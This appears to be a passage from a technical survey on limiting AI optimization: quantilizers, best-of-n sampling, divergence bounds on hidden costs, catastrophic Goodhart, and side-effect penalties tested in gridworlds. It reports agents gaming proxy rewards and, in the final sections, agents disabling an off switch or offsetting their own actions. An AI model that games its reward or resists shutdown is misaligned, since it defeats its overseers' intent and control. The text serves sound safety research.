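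The maximizers all gamed their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. Quantilizing made little difference in Hopper at larger values of q, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two tasks.

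In theory, quantilizing should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the hidden part of the reward has a ceiling (zero, for never using the trick) and the guarantee therefore applies. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems ignore: the quantilizer is built from only a sample of demonstrations, and the network only approximates the distribution it should copy. Dataset size may also have mattered, since the top 1% of the data is about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, but nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. Hopper's proxy was also a good one within the human data, where players who leaned further forward tended to score better, so selecting on it gave the network better play to imitate.

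These results are decent evidence that staying near human behavior prevents crude hacks. They are only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating humans, because imitation avoided the same hacks and usually did slightly better.

### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but language-model developers routinely use something close to it, called best-of-n sampling. The reference policy generates n replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This requires neither training nor computing any probabilities.

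Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution that results. Let F be the chance that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than reply y, and let G be the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two replies tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

Fⁿ − Gⁿ

because all n draws must score no higher than y, and they must not all score lower. F and G differ by exactly the reference probability of y. Since neither exceeds one, their nth powers differ by at most n times as much. Best-of-n therefore makes no reply more than n times likelier, which is the cap of a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With n = 10, the three-response example comes out at 0.03 for the plain answer, 0.88 for the better answer and 0.10 for the hack, close to the 0.1-quantilizer's 0, 0.90 and 0.10.

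The match is not perfect, because best-of-n has no sharp cutoff. Ten bad draws in a row produce a bad reply. If there are a great many possible replies, the average reply from best-of-10 ranks at about the 91st percentile of the reference policy's output, against the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer with the same cap. In exchange, best-of-n stays closer to the reference in KL terms. A reply at percentile u, written as a fraction, has a density ratio of n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that over the chosen replies gives

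ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 10 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the reference policy, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.91 nats. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 corresponds to choosing the best of about 8,100 samples, although a policy trained to that target may make an individual rare reply far more than 8,100 times likelier.

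Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the reference policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. A policy that always chooses the good one is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is often true of long texts. In the three-response example with n = 10, the true figure is 1.09 nats, while the formula gives 1.40.

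*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n is also essentially what KL-penalized training would produce if the reward were first transformed in a particular way that preserves the ranking. The transformation follows from the density ratio above. Apart from a constant, n × uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) × ln u), which is the reward-tilted reference with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). That reward can never exceed zero. If the reward model rated the hack at 10 or at a million instead of 3, a KL-penalized policy trained on the original reward would shift toward it, while best-of-n and the quantilizer would not change, since both use only the ranking.

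### Selecting too hard

Ignoring the size of the reward does not stop either method from hacking. In auctions, the winning bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item, and the top-scoring reply likewise tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² over the reference policy's replies. They bounded how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by two terms, here without constants and logarithms:

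C × R / n + √(n × ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, and C measures how rare the comparison policy's replies are under the reference policy. With more samples, the first term shrinks because a good reply is likelier to be among them, and the second grows because an overrated reply is too. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows with √n, so a better proof couldn't remove the √n growth. The second term grows more slowly than the factor of n in the quantilizer's bound because it rests on a stronger assumption. A small mean squared error rules out rare, enormous mistakes that a small average error permits.

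On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, increasing the number of samples n in best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to n setting both how widely the system searches and how far it strays from the reference. Their alternative controls the straying separately with a chi-squared penalty, and its guarantee does not weaken with more samples.

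Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as n rises, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A developer who can measure the true reward on some examples can therefore look for the peak and stop there. They also tested a softer rule, which draws n replies and picks one at random with a preference for high scores, so that a single overrated reply does not decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same rule to robot control and reports that the robot policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions added eight or nine percentage points at good settings, but most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was very weak.

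### How safe the reference has to be

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, so the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is risky. If the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might cause one in every thousand. To bring the quantilizer's risk down to one in a million, the reference policy's risk would have to be one in a billion, and nobody can establish that by watching samples.

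Hard tasks require a looser cap. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and at that setting any one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. Safety then depends on whether successes are much more common under the reference policy than disasters that score equally well. If they are ten times as common before selection, they remain ten times as common afterward, however small q is.

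Defenders of quantilizers can reply that the fair comparison is with a maximizer, which offers no bound, in cases where the reference policy is safe and the task needs little selection. They can also improve the reference policy. A language model prompted to continue the work of an outstanding chemist will solve chemistry problems more often than one prompted with an average student's work, so q can be larger. The system's safety then depends on how the model imitates the chemist, and a model that predicts people imperfectly may do this badly.

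### How much selection can add

Selection is also a weak form of optimization, which limits its danger and its usefulness. Choosing the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information, and the best of a thousand about 10. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bounds the gain from selection when the quality of replies follows a normal distribution. Even with a perfect judge, the best of N replies is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical one. The limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand replies and 5.3 for a million.

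Some critics use this to argue that quantilizers add nothing new. They compare a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ to a perfect optimizer that may output only n bits. If the reference distribution favors plans with short descriptions, as it would if one generated plans by running random computer programs, then the optimizer's n-bit plan has a reference probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, and a quantilizer with about that q does at least as well. Conversely, the optimizer could fix a pseudo-random list of plans drawn from the reference distribution. One of the first 2ⁿ or so plans will probably rank in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to give its position. The two are therefore equally powerful, up to a constant number of extra bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view they should find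 quantilizers no more satisfactory.

The equivalence covers each agent's score on the proxy but not hidden costs. An optimizer that picks one of a million plans people might have made is doing best-of-n sampling, so the cap still holds. An optimizer that writes its own 20-bit program has no such cap, because the program may do something no person would. The first half of the argument also depends on using random programs as the reference distribution. If the reference distribution is human actions instead, a short program can be astronomically unlikely, and a quantilizer will then almost never run it. The critics are still right that quantilizers have modest power, since one with a q of one in a thousand does roughly what a person would do on the best of a thousand days.

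That may be enough for many purposes. Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between quality and KL divergence with n below 1,000, and cite experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat KL-penalized reinforcement learning on that trade-off.

### Repeated choices

The cap applies to a single choice, so it multiplies when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. If an agent chooses each of 100 tokens from the better half of the reference distribution, each token becomes at most twice as likely, but the whole text can become up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely.

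Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, and its reward is their sum. The reference policy picks both uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers always exceed 0.875. Under the reference policy this happens once in 64 tries on average, so those pairs become 64 times likelier. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair as a single choice with the same q, it picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times likelier.

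Quantilizing each choice separately is harmless if the hidden costs add up across choices, because each choice then has at most 1/q times its usual cost, and so does the total. But choices can be harmful in combination. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. If the reference policy trades at random, each purchase or sale has a probability of one half, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. A sequence of a million trades could still spell out a dangerous program that random trading would essentially never produce.

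One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the cap covers everything the agent does. A language model would then choose among complete replies instead of tokens. For an agent that works for months, all of the selection would amount to one choice among 1/q possible plans for the whole period, which is very little optimization for so much activity.

An intermediate, multi-step version of the quantilizer assumes that each state of the environment can carry a hidden cost and that these costs add up over time. It penalizes a policy according to the largest factor by which the policy increases the time spent in any state, compared with the reference policy. This is no longer the same as sampling from a top fraction, because an agent cannot visit states in arbitrary proportions. If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, the best policy can choose actions based only on the current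 state, though it generally has to randomize. An algorithm based on linear programming can compute this policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But in the trading system, the state has to include the full record of past trades for the penalty to cover a dangerous sequence of trades, and the number of possible records doubles every minute.

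## How much hidden cost each measure of closeness lets through

The quantilizer's cap on the density ratio limits even costs missing from the objective. Limits on other measures of closeness, such as KL divergence, also bound these hidden costs, but how well depends on how the costs are distributed under the reference policy. The measures differ most for rare disasters.

### Three bounds

Write w for the density ratio of a reply and C for its hidden cost. The expected cost under the new policy is the average of w × C over the reference policy's replies. If w never exceeds R and the cost is never negative, then

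expected cost under the new policy ≤ R × (expected cost under the reference policy)

which is the quantilizer's guarantee with R = 1/q.

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's replies. Since w averages to one, the change in expected cost equals the average of (w − 1) × (C − average C). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

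change in expected cost ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the cost under the reference policy)

The bound for KL divergence follows from the exact solution of the penalized objective. For any reward, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is at most β ln Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β). Putting the hidden cost in place of the reward and rearranging gives

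expected cost under the new policy ≤ β × KL + β × ln(average of exp(C/β) under the reference policy)

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It holds for every positive β, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) describes the same relation as a way to bound rare-event probabilities when the model of a system may be wrong.

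The density-ratio bound requires the cost to have a finite average under the reference policy, the chi-squared bound requires a finite variance, and the KL bound requires a finite average of exp(C/β) for at least one β. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a cost above t is 1/t³ for t above 1. The average cost is then 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. Capping the density ratio at 2.72 keeps the expected cost below 4.1, and limiting the chi-squared divergence to 1.72 keeps it below 2.7. But exp(C/β) has an infinite average for every β, so no KL budget above zero limits the expected cost.

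KL divergence lets through much less hidden cost when tails are light. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the formula to rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With the best choice of β, the average changes by at most σ√(2 × KL). This explains the square-root relationship between reward and KL divergence, which the Bayesian reading of the penalty did not explain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact result in which the optimal policy's gain in reward depends on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For a normally distributed reward, the two divergences are equal and the square-root bound becomes an equality.

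### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

A fair comparison of the bounds sets each limit to the lowest value that still allows the same policy, here a quantilizer with q = 1/e. This quantilizer makes the top 37% of the reference policy's replies e times as likely and drops the rest, so its largest density ratio is e, or 2.72. The log of that ratio is 1 for every reply it gives, so its KL divergence is 1 nat. Its chi-squared divergence is (1/e) × e² − 1, or 1.72.

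Suppose that the reference policy causes a catastrophe once in a million replies, and that the proxy reward is highest for the catastrophe. The optimizer makes the catastrophe as likely as the limit on departure allows and keeps the other replies in the same proportions to one another. The table shows how often the catastrophe can then happen, and how often it can happen if the reference policy causes it only once in a billion replies.

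| Limit | Reference rate of one in a million | Reference rate of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2.72 | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1.72 | 0.13% | 0.0041% |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |

At a probability of 9.5%, the catastrophe is about 95,000 times likelier than under the reference policy. The log of that factor is only 11.5, and it applies to 9.5% of the new policy's replies, so it contributes 1.09 nats. The remaining replies are slightly less likely than before, which subtracts 0.09 and leaves a total of about 1 nat. The chi-squared divergence uses the factor itself instead of its log, so it reaches its limit at a much lower probability of catastrophe.

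If the catastrophe costs a million dollars, the reference policy's expected hidden cost is one dollar per reply. The new policy's could be up to $2.72 under the ratio cap, about $1,300 under the chi-squared limit and about $95,000 under the KL budget. Making the catastrophe a thousand times rarer under the reference policy reduces the new policy's worst-case risk by a factor of 1,000 under the ratio cap and 32 under the chi-squared limit, but by a factor of less than 2 under the KL budget.

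These are worst cases. For the KL-penalized optimum to reach 9.5%, the proxy reward for the catastrophe has to be about 11.6β higher than for everything else. If catastrophic replies score no better than the reference policy's average reply, the optimum makes them no more likely than before. The budget fails when the proxy reward favors catastrophic replies.

All three measures belong to one family, the *Rényi divergences*, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose as a replacement for KL. The Rényi divergence of order α is

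ln(average of w^α under the reference policy) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the log of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the log of the largest density ratio. The quantilizer above has a divergence of exactly 1 at every order. A limit of 1 at order 4 would let the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe reach 0.0066%, which is between what the chi-squared limit and the ratio cap allow. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses these divergences to bound how much the probability of a rare event can shift when a model's parameters change.

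### Total variation is worse

The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The quantilizer with q = 1/e has a total variation distance of 0.63 from the reference policy. A limit of 0.63 would allow the catastrophe in 63% of replies, even if the reference policy never caused it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, that when an agent maximizes its proxy reward within a total-variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become likelier than under the reference policy. Suppose some other action had become likelier, and move a little of its probability to an optimal action. Taking the probability away reduces the distance by that amount, and adding it to the optimal action increases the distance by at most the same amount.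 The new policy stays within the limit and earns more proxy reward, so the old policy did not maximize it.

In the earlier three-response example, optimizing under a total-variation limit of 0.1 moves ten percentage points of probability from the plain answer to the hack and none to the better answer. This lowers true reward from 0.28 to 0.18, and any other limit above zero would also lower it.

The theorem holds even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of someone trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues regard KL divergence as the safer choice because anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible at any finite KL divergence. A language model used as the reference policy rules out almost nothing, so that advantage shrinks to a modest penalty on rare events.

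### Catastrophic Goodhart

The catastrophe in the example had a fixed size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error that can be any size. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the catastrophic version, a policy gets arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

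Their first theorem shows that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can reach arbitrarily high average reward within any KL budget above zero, however small.

To construct such a policy, we choose a high threshold t and a number c. We raise the total probability of replies scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the rest so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The replies above the threshold now add at least c to the average reward. Their contribution to the KL divergence is c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability rose. This log is less than ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold drives the KL divergence to zero while the gain in reward stays at c or more.

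The following figures use c = 100 and a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Share of replies above it | KL divergence in nats | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 | 151 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 151 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | 151 |

With an exponential tail, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the same construction requires about c nats however high the threshold is. With a normal distribution, ln(1/p) grows faster than t, so more extreme rewards require more nats.

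If the true reward is light-tailed, the KL bound applies to it, so as these policies' divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero, any gain in average true reward over the reference policy also shrinks to zero. This half of the argument does not assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. They raise the probability of whole texts according to each text's reward, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce that distribution. Texts on the same side of the threshold keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence over texts is no larger than the divergence over rewards.

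Someone who sampled from the policy in the third row of figures would see the reference policy's behavior in 9,999 replies out of 10,000. The developers would be more likely to notice the problem during training, because ordinary reinforcement learning has to sample a reply before reinforcing it, and a reward in the millions is easy to spot. That safeguard would fail if a model worked out how its reward was computed and produced the extreme reply without having been reinforced for it, but this danger is more speculative.

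### Light tails help if the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the true reward of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls toward zero, provided that the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper bound.

This follows from the formula for the optimum, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β). The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so this factor equals exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore gets the same true reward as one trained on the true reward at the same β, though its KL divergence from the reference policy is higher because it also optimizes for the error. If the true reward and the error are also normally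 distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

Kwa and colleagues find the same division between heavy and light tails when they instead model optimization as keeping only replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, almost every reply above a very high threshold passes because of its error, and the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's. A cap on the density ratio therefore limits the harm from selection but doesn't make extreme selection useful.

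Kwa and colleagues think that the error in real reward models is not independent of the true reward. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Replies with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies have no error. Above a high enough threshold of measured reward, nearly every reply is a mediocre one with a large error, so the true reward stops improving.

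Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence and worked out the case where the true reward and the error are jointly normal. At high thresholds, the share of the proxy reward that is real approaches

(V + K) / (V + E + 2K)

where V is the variance of the true reward, E the variance of the error and K their covariance. The KL-penalized optimum divides its gains in the same ratio. If V is larger than E, the share is always positive, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call the result benign. With V = 1, E = 4 and K = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each point of proxy reward costs a quarter point of true reward. Both tails are as light as one could ask for.

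Heavy-tailed errors can also make further optimization harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and show that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which the error tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives the true reward to its minimum. The true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from independent errors.

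### The tails of real reward models

Whether catastrophic Goodhart threatens current systems depends partly on the tails of their reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a language model is a more realistic reference policy than a random token generator.

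Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best text they found was very unlikely under Llama, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise average reward by 0.026. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would sample from the top 1/630,000 of Llama's replies and gain far more reward.

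This is good evidence that the construction behind the theorem would not have worked with the texts found. It is weaker evidence about what a better search would find, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports similar results for a newer reward model (Skywork). In nine further samples from competition mathematics, the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of each distribution was irregular.

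Even with normal tails, selection can go wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In a small sample the higher average usually wins. In a large one, the best-scoring answer comes from the distribution with the wider spread. For normal distributions, they estimate that wrong answers catch up at about

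n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.3 larger, this happens at about 260 samples. The independence assumption fails because the error depends on whether the answer is correct. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and they suggest dependence as the likely reason true reward fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments.

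### Whether training would find these policies

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but not that training would reach one. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a fixed β, the penalized objective has no maximum, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit than that the divergence would go to zero. If both grew, the true reward might grow too.

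They are more pessimistic about a hard KL budget, or a controller that holds the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues used. Under either limit, a light-tailed true reward can rise only so far. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. Once the expected proxy reward is very large, making ordinary replies worse reduces that reward only slightly and frees part of the KL budget for hacking. The argument is informal, and they offer no experiment to support it.

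### Bounding the reward or the ratio

A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. With a fixed β, a bounded reward also caps the density ratio, which limits costs the proxy ignores. At common settings, however, the cap is too high to give much protection against rare disasters.

A KL budget sets no such fixed cap, because the budget determines β. If the one-in-a-million catastrophe has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a budget of 1 nat lets the catastrophe's probability rise to 9.5%, whereas a penalty with β = 1 holds it to 0.00027%.

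The bound has to apply to each reply's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average reward instead makes matters worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can gain only by reducing its KL divergence, and rare, extreme hacks keep the average high with the least divergence.

Bounding rewards can also distort the task. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping does less damage when the raw score is not the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

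The other remedy is to penalize large density ratios more heavily than KL does. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) carries chi-squared limits over to the states a policy visits. Zhang and colleagues derived the best policy under a Rényi limit of any order α above 1. It drops every reply whose reward r is below some cutoff t, and gives the others a density ratio proportional to

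(r − t)^(1/(α − 1))

At order 2, the ratio rises linearly with the reward, whereas at the KL optimum it rises exponentially. As the order increases, the exponent approaches zero and the ratio approaches the same value for every reply above the cutoff, so the policy becomes a quantilizer in the limit.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and scored its replies with a stronger one. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of replies but exaggerates the extremes. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, where the policy searched for nonsensical token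 sequences that a reward model overrates.

The comparison somewhat favors the higher orders. β was 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β penalizes departure from the reference policy more strictly at order 4 than at order 1. Some of the stability may simply come from staying closer to that policy.

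## Side-effect penalties: choosing a baseline and measuring change from it

The measures of closeness discussed so far compare how likely two policies are to choose each reply. Impact regularization compares states of the world: the state a system has produced and a baseline state that its designers treat as undisturbed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

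task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline state)

The designers choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight β separately. The penalty is meant to save them from listing everything the agent should leave alone. Suppose one agent has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path, and another has to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough that the first agent takes an extra second or two to go around the vase, but small enough that the second agent still breaks the eggs.

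### Worlds with the AI on and off

The proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that Taylor and colleagues discussed uses a world without the AI as its baseline. The full version, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), gives the AI the objective u − μR, where u is the task, R the impact and μ the weight on impact. To make the baseline a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein send the signal that starts the AI through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares its predictions for the world where the signal got through with those for the world where it did not.

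Those two worlds differ in the position of almost every particle, so the comparison has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

R = the largest value of |P(v, if the AI is on) − P(v, if the AI is off)|

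over every possible set of readings v. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

The formula uses probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In one example, the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's choice then decides an election. The formula is meant not to count this as high impact, since any number of small things could have swung such a close vote. KL divergence fails as the measure here because the event "the AI is on" has a probability of one in the first world and zero in the second, which makes the divergence infinite.

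### Three baselines

Experiments need a baseline that a program can compute. The simplest is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so a penalty for departing from that state can reward the agent for taking the dish off the belt, a behavior they call *interference*.

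The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the meal incurs no penalty. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

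*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop the agent from undoing its own work to avoid a penalty. This baseline is what would have happened if, starting from the previous state, the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent incurs one penalty for rescuing the vase. At the next step, the baseline already includes the safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

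Comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both states for some time. The vase breaks only in the simulation that follows the agent's action, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later moments.

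### Measuring the change

One natural deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the quickest route takes and γ is a discount factor of at most one. (If the outcome of an action is uncertain, R is the average of this under the best policy.) The unreachability measure is

1 − R(current; baseline)

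It equals one after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. To make the penalty depend on the size of the change, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss of reachability over all states s:

average over s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

Suppose a room's state consists only of whether each of two vases is intact or broken, and γ is 1. With both vases intact, all four combinations are reachable. After the agent breaks one vase, two are still reachable, and the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, only one is, and the penalty is 0.75. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both.

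*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could still collect by taking action a in state s and pursuing that goal from then on. The penalty is

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

This penalty is first divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing) to remove the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. The agent's reward is then its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty. The idea is that what the designers really want is probably linked to many other goals. For example, spilling paint on a factory floor hampers every goal that requires a clean floor.

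AUP also penalizes increases in what the agent can achieve, which relative reachability ignores. Suppose the designers are about to shut the agent down. After a shutdown it can achieve nothing, so disabling the off switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with the default. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. AUP penalizes it heavily because it uses the absolute value of the change, but this can also discourage useful changes that open up new options.

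### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure in simple grid environments. They scored the agents with a hidden performance measure, an idea from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which also supplied one of the tasks. In that task, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can take a shortcut by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a longer route and push it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of this task to test language-model agents. In that version, the shortcut earns a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the longer route earns 43 on both. A penalty therefore has to reduce the shortcut's visible score by at least two points more than the longer route's.

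Scores are scaled so that 0 is the unsafe behavior and 1 is the best hidden performance. On the box task, an agent without a penalty scored 0. Unreachability also scored 0 with every baseline, because both ways of moving the box are irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. In the sushi restaurant, the agent without a penalty scored 0.8, but adding either of those two measures with a starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0. On the vase task, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline because of offsetting, but performed well with the stepwise baseline.

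The experiments used whichever β gave the best performance for each penalty and environment. The failures are therefore convincing, since no tested value prevented them. The successes show only that a good β exists, and designers outside a test environment have no hidden score to help them find it.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tasks. Every agent in the table except the one without a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its environment.

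| Penalty | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
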